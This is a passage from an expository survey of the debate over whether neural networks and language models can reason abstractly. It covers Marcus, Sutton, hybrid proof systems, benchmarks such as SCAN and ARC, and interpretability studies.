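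The complaint about separate parts matters less for machines than for the theory of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know how human thought works. Someone asking whether a network can reason abstractly can accept the second half of their dilemma, because a network that had learned to behave like a symbolic system would have that ability. The other complaint, that nothing in a network's basic design guarantees systematic thought, still applies to machines, so a network has to acquire systematic thought in training. Experiments on how networks combine familiar parts in new ways can test whether it does.

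### Marcus on variables

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applied a similar argument to learning in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). In the equation y = 3x + 2, x is a variable that can stand for any number, so someone who understands the equation can use it for a number nobody has ever tried. Marcus argued that people learn such rules, even as infants, while the usual neural networks learn only patterns that hold near the examples they were trained on.

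His standard case is the identity function, the rule that the output is the same as the input. Suppose a network with four input units and four output units learns from these examples:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 0010 | 0010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 1100 | 1100 |

Given 1111 as the next input, most people would answer 1111, but a simple network tends to answer 1110. Each output unit has its own weights, and the fourth unit learned to give 0 because its correct answer was 0 in every training example. The other three units may have learned to copy, but the fourth doesn't share their weights.

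The network has made no logical mistake, because two rules fit the examples equally well: "copy the input" and "copy the first three digits and write 0". People prefer the first rule, and abstracting from only a few examples depends on such preferences. A designer can give a network the same preference by using the same weights for every digit position, so that what it learns about the first three digits also applies to the fourth.

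Marcus can fairly say that this designer has built in something very like a variable, but in that case his example shows a weakness of one type of network, not of learning in general. Today's language models share weights in this way, applying the same weights at every position in a text, though they may have other gaps. It is also harder now to tell when a question lies outside their training data, because the data include much of what people have written.

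In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus proposed combining neural networks with symbolic systems. He thought networks were good at perception and symbols were good at inference and abstraction. He has long argued against using networks alone, a narrower claim than that machines will never reason abstractly.

### Can prediction produce a new idea?

Two other arguments are about finding new ideas. The AI researcher Erik Larson based his on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction is working out what must be true if the premises are true, induction is generalising from cases, and abduction is guessing an explanation for puzzling facts. Larson's examples of abduction include Copernicus's guess that the planets circle the Sun and the reasoning of Poe's detective Dupin, who works out from baffling clues that the murderer was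 an orangutan.

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Larson argues that classical AI rests on deduction and machine learning on induction, and that no combination of the two produces abduction. Any set of facts has endless possible explanations, and nobody knows how to program a machine to pick out the plausible ones. Mind Matters' *No AI Overlords?* (2021) quotes a review in which William Dembski says that abduction lacks an adequate computational form "for now". Mind Matters goes further, saying that some of the thought processes needed are not computations.

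Deduction, induction and abduction describe how conclusions relate to evidence, not the mechanism that produces them. A mechanical process can therefore reach a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. For example, when an agent reads an error message and guesses that a file has moved, the guess doesn't follow from the message, but the agent can test it by looking for the file. The agent learned in training which causes are likely. This is the sifting of hypotheses that Larson thought nobody could program, and the agent does it without anyone having programmed it directly.

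One of Larson's examples was already out of date. He pointed to sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", where the reader has to work out who "they" refers to. Mind Matters reports that machines did no better than chance on these, but language models had scored above 90% on a standard set of them in 2019.

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that AI predicts from past data, while people form theories about causes and then act on the world to produce new data. A person may therefore reasonably believe something that the available data don't yet support. They call this a data-belief asymmetry, and their main example is heavier-than-air flight.

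Around 1900, years of failed attempts and the doubts of eminent scientists such as Lord Kelvin made powered flight seem hopeless. The Wright brothers believed it was possible, and worked on lift, propulsion and control as separate problems. When their gliders produced less lift than they had calculated from published tables, they built a wind tunnel in 1901 and measured about 200 wing shapes. A system that only predicted how the literature of 1900 would continue might have repeated both the doubts about flight and the errors in the tables.

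This describes well how the Wrights differed from a library, but a learned system can go beyond its training data. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, created its own data by playing millions of games against itself. Agents do something similar when they run experiments in code. They can do this quickly only where a computer can supply the results. Testing a new wing requires a wind tunnel, where a machine's speed is much less of an advantage.

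Like the Wrights, many inventors have held on to beliefs that the data didn't support, and most of them were wrong. Felin and Holweg's example therefore shows only that a bold theory is valuable when it is right, and choosing the right one takes research judgement.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the objection more bluntly. According to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he describes a language model as a system with gigantic memory and retrieval that does not invent new solutions. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). He praised its "creative problem solving" and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. Because the problem was open, the model had no published solution to retrieve. LeCun could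 still say that it recombined known techniques, but most mathematicians also work that way.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher who later shared the Turing Award for that work, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He writes that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress slows, and a general method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes their programs.

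In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that relied on less of this knowledge and more computation. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, then replaced them with neural networks. Sutton thinks the pattern repeats because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to plan each project as if the amount available were fixed. He recommends search and learning, the two methods that benefit most from extra computation. "We want AI agents that can discover like we can," he writes, rather than ones that contain what we have discovered.

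In his essay, Sutton argues against hand-written knowledge, but people often cite it as evidence that neural networks outperform symbolic systems. Explicit rules can serve a general method as well as a specialised one. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, one of Sutton's main examples, was a symbolic system that won by searching through enormous numbers of moves.

Critics think Sutton overstates the case. Scientific American points out that Stockfish, the best chess program, combines a neural network with a search through the tree of legal moves. Sutton himself mentions that modern vision networks have convolution built in, which applies the same small pattern detector across a whole picture. Researchers chose that design because objects look much the same wherever they appear. If some built-in structure is acceptable, the disagreement is about how much to include.

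Built-in structure is most useful when examples are scarce. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao used a neural network to recognise objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She told Nature that a pure network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, and that her hybrid system needed a tenth as many. With a hundredth as many, it still reached 92%. Marcus describes a similar result from an experiment at Tufts University in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. A hybrid system solved a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely learned robot model. On a four-block version that none of the systems had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the learned models never did.

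Sutton could call these results the short-term gains that his pattern predicts. The puzzle also favours a hybrid, because its rules are short and people already know them. But a system that needs a hundredth of the data is better at abstracting from few examples, even if another system eventually catches up by using more. The bitter lesson also depends on computation continuing to get cheaper, which electricity and manufacturing may soon limit.

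Sutton isn't enthusiastic about language models either. Although he wrote the essay that supporters of scaling cite most often, he doesn't believe that scaling present models is enough. He thinks language models are full of human knowledge, because people wrote the text they learn from. In a speech reported by 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, he called for agents that keep learning from their own actions and rewards, as a baby does, and work out the regularities of the world for themselves. He estimated that this might take 5, 10 or even 20 years. IBM's *Der Mann, der der KI das Lernen beigebracht hat* quotes him as saying that more computing power helps but isn't the central part of intelligence.

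### How a hybrid system proves a theorem

Many of the systems in this dispute now combine learned networks with symbolic rules. The clearest case is a language model that proposes the steps of a proof while a proof checker, such as Lean, accepts or rejects them. For example, the model might propose a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, and Lean would check it using its definition of an even number as one that equals some whole number added to itself.

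1. A person or a model writes the theorem in Lean's language. Lean displays what is given (a and b are even) and what remains to be proved (a + b is even).
2. The language model suggests using the definition of "even". Lean applies it: a = r + r and b = s + s for some whole numbers r and s. What remains is to find a number t for which a + b = t + t.
3. The model suggests t = r × s. Lean lets it try, which leaves the equation r + r + s + s = r × s + r × s. The model calls a routine for checking algebra. The routine fails, and Lean returns an error.
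4. The model reads the error, goes back and suggests t = r + s. This time the routine succeeds.
5. Lean checks the complete proof from beginning to end and accepts it.

Lean could verify r + s once the model had suggested it, but Lean's rules did not favor trying r + s before r × s. If there is any insight in this proof, it is in the model's choice. The checker makes the proof reliable, so the model can guess freely, since a bad guess wastes only a little time. On harder theorems, a system may keep thousands of partial proofs open and use the network to choose which to continue. Developers can also train the network on the steps that worked, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof, so the checker helps improve the guesses of later versions.

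Hybrids divide the work in other ways too. In AlphaGeometry, also from Google DeepMind, a symbolic program takes most of the steps by working out everything that follows from a diagram. When it gets stuck, a language model provides the unexpected step by suggesting a point or a line to add. In AlphaGo, a network picked out a few promising moves so that the program didn't have to search them all.

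Joining a learned network to a symbolic program doesn't guarantee a good result. Scientific American reports that Marcus and Lenat asked GPT-3 to translate an English question into Cyc's language. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The translation looked right at first, but it had the date touching the blue object. A symbolic program can reason perfectly from such a sentence and still reach nonsense. A proof checker has the same limitation, because it can't check whether the formal theorem matches what its author meant.

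### Who claims the credit

Marcus thinks the success of hybrids vindicates him. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) recalls that the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compared hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine when one could build an electric car. OpenAI nevertheless began letting its models run Python code in 2023, and models with such tools did much better on several difficult tests. The AI researcher François Chollet agrees that a language model with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic.

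Marcus found more support in March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming agent. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, also by Marcus (2026), highlights a 3,167-line part that consists largely of if-then conditions, with 486 branch points. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

The amount of ordinary code in an agent is a poor guide to what that code contributes. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) cites an estimate that 98.4% of Claude Code is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the program carries out the model's requests. But Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says his team deletes instructions and code with each new model. He says most of what remains, apart from the user interface, is security, permissions and automatic checks. If so, the rules keep the model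 under control, and the network does more and more of the problem-solving.

Rules are good at controlling what a model produces. In a 2024 OpenAI test, a model trained to answer in an exact format did so 93% of the time, and adding a rule that made other formats impossible raised this to 100%. This control is useful, but it is unrelated to insight in any of the six senses.

Sutton told Nature that adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is "probably a mistake". Yet Lean and Python don't fit his description of the mistake very well, because they are general tools that contain no hints about how to prove a particular theorem or fix a particular bug. They let a network search further and learn from the results, as he recommends in his essay. A hybrid of a network and these tools can therefore support both Marcus's view that networks should use symbols and Sutton's view that they should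 find their own solutions.

LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Marcus believes that LeCun has since changed sides by joining a company that works on reasoning and on world models, which are systems that predict the effects of actions. LeCun gives a different account in *AI for the Real World*, where Gamble quotes him as saying that language models work well in mathematics and coding because symbol manipulation is "the substrate of reasoning" in those fields. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he made much the same argument in Seoul in October 2026 and added that most information in the physical world is far harder to predict than language.

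LeCun held to this view in November, after the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found in collaboration with Claude. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate* (2026) reports that LeCun answered claims of superintelligence by saying that there were still no cars that could drive themselves anywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. One reader objected that a 17-year-old already has 17 years of training before learning to drive.

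LeCun's comparison is a reasonable objection to the claim that machines can now do everything people can. But it doesn't support the claim that machines lack insight in mathematics, because if manipulating symbols is enough for reasoning there, machines can reason abstractly in the subject people most often offer as the model of abstract thought. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with his remark that language models don't invent new solutions.

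### Is "learned systems will fail" still testable?

The claim that networks can't reason abstractly was easy to test before they could write and run code. Now a model given Marcus's four examples can write a one-line program that returns its input, and run it on 1111. The network still does the abstraction, which Marcus argued it would do poorly. It infers from the examples that the rule is "copy" and writes the rule in a form that works for any input. A critic can credit the program's symbols, since the program handles the variable perfectly, but Python only carries out the rule that the network found.

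Some critics define "symbolic" so broadly that their prediction would be almost impossible to refute. Marcus counts code interpreters as symbolic, along with programs that make a model try several solutions and combine the results. Every network also runs inside some ordinary program. If any such program makes a system a hybrid, critics can credit symbols for every success and still blame networks for every failure. However, Marcus says in a post about his 2022 article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that his claim was only ever about scaling language models by themselves.

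Researchers can still test that claim if they say beforehand what the model may use, for example by forbidding it to run code. Apple's researchers did this in 2025 with the Tower of Hanoi, and the models failed at eight discs, although the same kind of model did much better when other researchers let it write a program. People also make mistakes when they carry out long sequences of moves without notes, so this tests accurate execution more than insight. A fairer test of pure networks came a month later, when experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, with no proof checker to correct them.

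Researchers can also change either the model or the harness, the software around it, while keeping the other fixed. Infobae gives an example of each from ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% with a minimal harness and 99.1% with one adapted to it, so the difference came from the harness. With the same minimal harness, the best score by any model rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November. Nobody had added rules to the harness, so that improvement came from the models.

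## Controlled experiments on abstract reasoning

Researchers can also keep the system fixed and rewrite a problem so that it looks unfamiliar but requires the same reasoning. A solver that reasons should do about as well as before, while one that relies on remembered answers should do worse. But the new version may be harder in some other way. If it requires more counting, for example, a lower score may only show that the solver counts badly.

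### New combinations of familiar words

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematic thought into a test called SCAN. In the test, neural networks had to translate commands such as "jump left twice" into actions such as "turn left, jump, turn left, jump". The language has only 13 words, but they combine into 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the standard choice for machine translation.

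After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the others right. Lake and Baroni then chose more carefully which commands to leave out. In one test, the training commands included "jump" only on its own but other verbs in every combination, such as "walk twice" and "run around left". The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. In another test, the new commands required longer sequences of actions than any in training, and the best score was 20.8%.

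When the networks had seen "turn left" only as a command on its own, they reached about 90% accuracy on longer commands containing it, probably because they had also seen the action of turning left in commands like "walk left". But one network that could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person understanding the first command but not the second. Lake and Baroni assumed that people would find the task easy but did not test any.

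In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) taught 25 people an invented language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles. "Wif" means green, "dax" red and "lug" blue. "Blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps the parts before and after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. After studying 14 examples, people got 80.7% of the new sentences exactly right.

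Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on 100,000 tasks of this sort. Each task had different meanings and rules, so the network could not succeed by memorising what any word meant. It scored 82.4% on the language that people had learned. The training included typical human mistakes at about the human rate, which makes the close match with people less remarkable. A more telling result is that the most systematic version of the network made no mistakes when it always gave its most probable answer.

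Similar training reduced the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test to 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same type of network with ordinary training. A network can therefore learn a good deal of systematic thinking through practice, without built-in rules. Even after this training, however, the network got every one of SCAN's longer sequences wrong.

Large language models have done better on the SCAN tests. In 2022, Google researchers got an OpenAI model to score at least 99% on the length test by giving it 14 worked examples and having it break each command into parts. SCAN had been online for years by then, so the model might have seen similar material in training. Lake and Baroni's preliminary tests did not settle how systematic GPT-4 was.

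### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m. They notice that only the last letter changed, describe the change as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet", and apply that rule to the new string. Someone who described the change as "replace the last letter with e" would answer i j k e. That rule also fits the example but is less abstract.

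Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave many letter-string analogy puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students. The harder ones reversed the second string, doubled its letters or replaced letters with words such as "cold, cool, warm". GPT-3 did better than the students overall. It also beat the average of 40 students on a new kind of puzzle, a grid of digits with one cell missing. Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text.

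Hodel and West disputed this in *Response* (2023), arguing that the methods were not enough to show reasoning about truly new problems. Their counter-test used an invented alphabet. If the alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and x y l k changes to x y l w, then t n j r should change to t n j q, because q follows r in this alphabet. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer t n j s. The question includes the whole new alphabet, so nobody has to memorise it.

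Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version with 263 people. On the simplest problems, averaged over ordinary, shuffled and symbol alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger. On the hardest problems all scores were low, and people got 26.0% right and GPT-4 19.5%.

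Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit grids. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to scores. But when the missing cell could be anywhere instead of always in the bottom right corner, GPT-4's score fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people scored 77.1%, slightly more than before. GPT-4 correctly located the missing cell in all nine trials of a separate check, so it had not misread the layout. This is good evidence that GPT-4's skill depended on the usual form of the puzzle.

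Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that problems with a shuffled alphabet also test counting. GPT-4 scored 21.7% on these problems and correctly gave the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did about as well as people. It used the code only to look up the letters' positions and worked out the analogy itself. When told not to run code, this version scored 22.5%.

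Counting probably explains much of the failure, but a later experiment suggests it doesn't explain everything. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave easy letter-string puzzles to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine and four language models. Each puzzle came in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols such as \*, @ and %.

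| Correct answers | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

In a separate check, Claude 3.5 could find the symbols before and after a given one about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its analogies still got worse. It could do the lookup alone but not reliably as one step of an analogy. However, Stevenson and colleagues limited every answer to ten tokens, which left the models no room to write out any working, whereas the children could think before they answered. The main comparison also included no reasoning models.

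All these puzzles test the ability to abstract from a few examples. They don't test the ability to find a new idea, because the researcher has already chosen the two things to compare. In *Have humans lost their analogical edge?*, Holyoak (2025) makes this point about his own results. A Roman engineer arrived at the wave theory of sound by noticing, without being given the comparison, that sound rebounds from walls as water waves rebound from the shore. Holyoak wrote that no AI had yet noticed such an analogy for itself, a claim that can be tested only against the record of discoveries.

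### Changed numbers and longer puzzles

Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic word problems, and turned them into templates with changeable names and numbers. All the models did worse when only the numbers changed, though the best ones lost very little. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy far more. One question asks how many kiwis someone picked over three days and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Such remarks lowered accuracy by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model and about 17 for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

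The study had no human comparison, and irrelevant numbers mislead people too. It therefore shows that the models' arithmetic was fragile, but not that it was more fragile than people's.

A newer model, GPT-5.4, is still sensitive to how a question is written. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added simulated typing errors to several kinds of test. GPT-5.4's scores fell by an average of 14.7 percentage points when it reasoned at length before answering, with the largest drop on GSM8K. The extra reasoning made it more sensitive to the errors. The study attributes the problem to the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces before the network receives it and may split a misspelt word into several unfamiliar ones. This is a failure of reading, but a careful human would usually notice the typing error and correct it.

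Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made puzzles longer instead of changing their wording. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of discs. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river. The researchers compared reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with similar models that answered directly. The direct models did better on the easiest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on those of medium difficulty, and both kinds failed completely on the hardest. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which they failed, the reasoning models also started to write less.

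Critics replied that the models had run out of space for their answers. A tower of n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, and at ten tokens a move the list would be longer than these models could write. In preliminary tests for *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), several models wrote a program to solve the 15-disc puzzle instead of listing the moves, very accurately and in under 5,000 tokens. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so the models may have reproduced the program from their training data.

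The limit on length also can't explain failures at nine or ten discs, where the full list has only 511 or 1,023 moves, but small slips could. If a solver gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution falls with every added move, to 77% for eight discs, 36% for ten and practically zero for 15. The same odds would apply to a person with pencil and paper, but a person would probably notice an illegal move and go back.

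The other objection is decisive for the river puzzle. A boat that holds three can't take six or more pairs across under the rules, yet Apple's researchers counted the models' inability to do it as failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both tests, using only solvable river puzzles, and models solved ones with more than 100 pairs. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could give the answer in stages. The original study therefore found a real weakness, but it lies in carrying out long procedures without mistakes.

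### Riddles that need a change of view

Riddles come closer to testing what psychologists call insight, which is restructuring a problem. A Japanese child might ask, "What *pan* can't you eat?" *Pan* means bread, and the listener has to stop thinking about bread to find the answer, *furaipan*, a frying pan. For *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues collected 201 such riddles and gave 120 of them to people and to language models that couldn't search the web. The 126 people averaged 52.9%. Reasoning models averaged 17.6% and other models 7.6%, but GPT-5, the newest of the 38 models, scored within the margin of error of the human average.

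The riddles came from a public website, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Mizumoto and colleagues argue that memory can't have helped much, because most scores were so low. That argument is reasonable for the models that failed, but it doesn't rule out that memory helped GPT-5.

The researchers also searched the models' written reasoning and found that some had thought of the right answer and then abandoned it. xAI's Grok 4 mentioned the correct answer in its working on 39% of the riddles it got wrong. Some of these mentions may be coincidental, since the search only matched words. The rest suggest that the model restructured the riddle but couldn't tell that it had succeeded, whereas a person who solves a riddle usually knows at once.

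*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) separates restructuring from memory more neatly, by pairing each riddle with an altered version that has no puzzle to solve. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday. Fascendini and colleagues made 30 such pairs and gave them to nine language models and 100 people.

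| Correct answers | Real riddles | Versions without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About nine in ten of the models' mistakes on the altered versions came from treating them as if they still had a trick. To test for memorization, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked for the rest. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. A model that had memorized a riddle was more likely to solve it, but less likely to solve the version without the trick. A high score on well-known riddles is therefore poor evidence of restructuring.

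Some of the altered versions were odd questions, and a person asked "What do you call a fly with wings?" might reasonably suspect a joke. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning for every model and asked for a single answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the results give little evidence of how the same models perform with extended reasoning on. Even so, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised most of the plain questions as plain and got 91% right overall, which shows that language models don't inevitably make this mistake.

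### Variables inside the network

Correct answers to altered problems could still come from a shortcut the experimenters didn't think of, so some researchers have looked at what happens inside the network. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama3-70B, a model from Meta whose weights are public, while it worked out simple rules. For example, the model might read "lamp fig lamp" and then "cup sky", and have to supply the next word. The rule is that the third word repeats the first, so the answer is "cup".

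Yang and colleagues found that the network does this in three steps, using attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another:

1. Heads in the early layers convert each word into something like a variable, which records its place in the pattern ("A" or "B") whatever the word is. "Lamp fig lamp" becomes A B A.
2. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern in terms of these variables. After A B comes A.
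3. Heads in the later layers look up the word that A now stands for, which is "cup".

These are much like the variables that Marcus thought ordinary networks don't learn. He had used the same patterns, ABA and ABB, in a well-known experiment with infants.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to find out when such variables appear. They measured a network's average activity at the word that reveals the rule, once for ABA examples and once for ABB. Then, while the network worked on an ABA problem, they subtracted the first average from its activity and added the second. If the network uses a variable, its answer should follow the ABB rule, whatever the words are.

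This almost never happened with 200 different training examples, but it happened every time with 100,000. A larger vocabulary and more rules had the same effect. When each word appeared in only one role during training, the networks still did almost perfectly on ordinary test problems, but switching the variable had hardly any effect. The networks with a small vocabulary also failed when Li and Webb reversed the words' roles. Two networks of the same design can therefore get the same high score even though one uses a rule and the other remembers which words go where.

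The network's design mattered surprisingly little. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seem suited to handling symbols, and variables still appeared. Variables appeared even in a multilayer perceptron, a much simpler and older type of network. This result is consistent with Marcus's example of a simple network that failed to learn "copy the input", because that network's four training examples were far from diverse.

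Evidence for more demanding rules is weaker. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) searched a similar Llama model for a single concept of "next" that would work for both shuffled alphabets and other lists. It did not find the expected sign of such a concept, perhaps because the tasks differed in other ways, and the model's accuracy fell as the alphabet became less familiar. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) gave small models letter strings in which the first letter changes to the one before it in the alphabet. After two examples, Google's Gemma always copied the unchanged third letter but got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time. The network needs a rule for what to do with a letter as well as a variable for the letter's place in the string.

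Both sides of the dispute over symbols can cite this work. Those who think abstract reasoning needs symbols can point out that networks that learned to reason abstractly turned out to contain something like symbols. Those who favour learning can reply that nobody put the symbols there. Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably have said that such a network is just hardware for a symbolic system. That may be true, but it would mean that training alone can produce a symbolic system. The claim that learned systems can't have variables is now hard to defend, at least for simple patterns like these.

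### What a failure or a success can show

Each failure in these experiments is a result for one model, on one date, with one set of instructions. It doesn't show what later models will do, let alone that no machine will ever succeed. On SCAN's "jump" test, models went from almost total failure to almost total success in six years because of a change in training. Publication also takes time. Stevenson and colleagues' comparison with children came out in April 2026 but tested models from 2024.

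A lower score on altered problems doesn't prove that a solver can't reason abstractly, because people's scores fall too. Lewis and Mitchell's human volunteers solved 75.4% of the simplest letter-string problems, but only 35.8% when the second string also differed in some way, such as having its order reversed.

Successes, by contrast, may overstate a model's ability to reason. Once researchers publish a test, its questions and answers, along with thousands of imitations, can end up in the training data of later models. Mizumoto and colleagues therefore keep 159 of their riddles private and plan to add others that have never been online. But even a private riddle may resemble public ones, so a stronger safeguard is to invent a new rule for every problem, as the designers of the ARC tests try to do.

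## Tests of learning unfamiliar rules: the ARC series

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice. A chess program, for example, can beat every living player and still be unable to learn noughts and crosses. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new task differs from earlier ones. If two people play a card game equally well, but one learned it in three rounds and the other in three hundred, the first is more intelligent by this measure, other things being equal.

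Of the six senses of insight, this comes closest to abstracting from few examples. With the paper, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the latest version, explains that each task in the original has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't solve another. The tasks use no words and need only "core knowledge", such as the idea that an object stays the same object when it moves, or that a closed shape has an inside.

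### One grid task

In each task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and has to make the same change to a new grid. Real grids have up to 30 by 30 squares and ten colours. Here is a much smaller invented task of the same kind, where G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is black:

```
            Before             After

Pair 1      G G G              G G G
            G . G              G Y G
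            G G G              G G G

Pair 2      G G G . G G G      G G G . G G G
            G . G . G . G      G . G . G Y G
            G . G . G G G      G . G . G G G

Test        G G G G            ?
            G . . G
            G G G G
```

The first pair fits many rules, including "colour the middle of the grid yellow" and "colour a black square yellow if it has green to its left and right". The second pair rules out both, because the middle square has green on both sides and stays black. Most people would settle on "fill whatever the green encloses" and colour both black squares in the test grid yellow.

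A solver could still propose the rule "colour a black square yellow if green touches it on all four sides". This also fits both pairs, but it would leave the test grid unchanged, because each black square there has another black square beside it. As in Marcus's example of copying digits, the solver has to prefer the rule that people prefer.

### Two versions in six years

The first ARC competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the secret tasks. The winning program was a symbolic system that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one turned every "before" grid into the matching "after" grid. A program like this might solve the green task if it had an operation for filling holes, but then the programmer would have done much of the abstraction.

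Similar searches got the best results for the next three years. In 2024 a learned method, test-time training, overtook them and reached 53.5%. It trains a network on the examples in the task it is about to solve, changing the network's weights before it answers.

Training larger language models on more text had done little to raise their scores. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), said they took four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Two people who tried the secret tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). More computation helped o3, but it had to go into reasoning about each task.

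ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids, but its tasks combined several rules or used symbols whose meaning the solver had to work out. People needed about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the first version. More than 400 untrained people tried the tasks, and at least two people solved each task. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3%.

ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, reported that the best competition entry had scored 24% by early December and that the best commercial model tested by then, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 37.6%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, at 50 cents a task.

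Some of that rise probably came from practice. The foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its working for one task, referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is how ARC's files number the colours. The testers had given it only the numbers and had not told it that the task came from ARC. It must have learned which colour each number stood for from ARC material in its training data.

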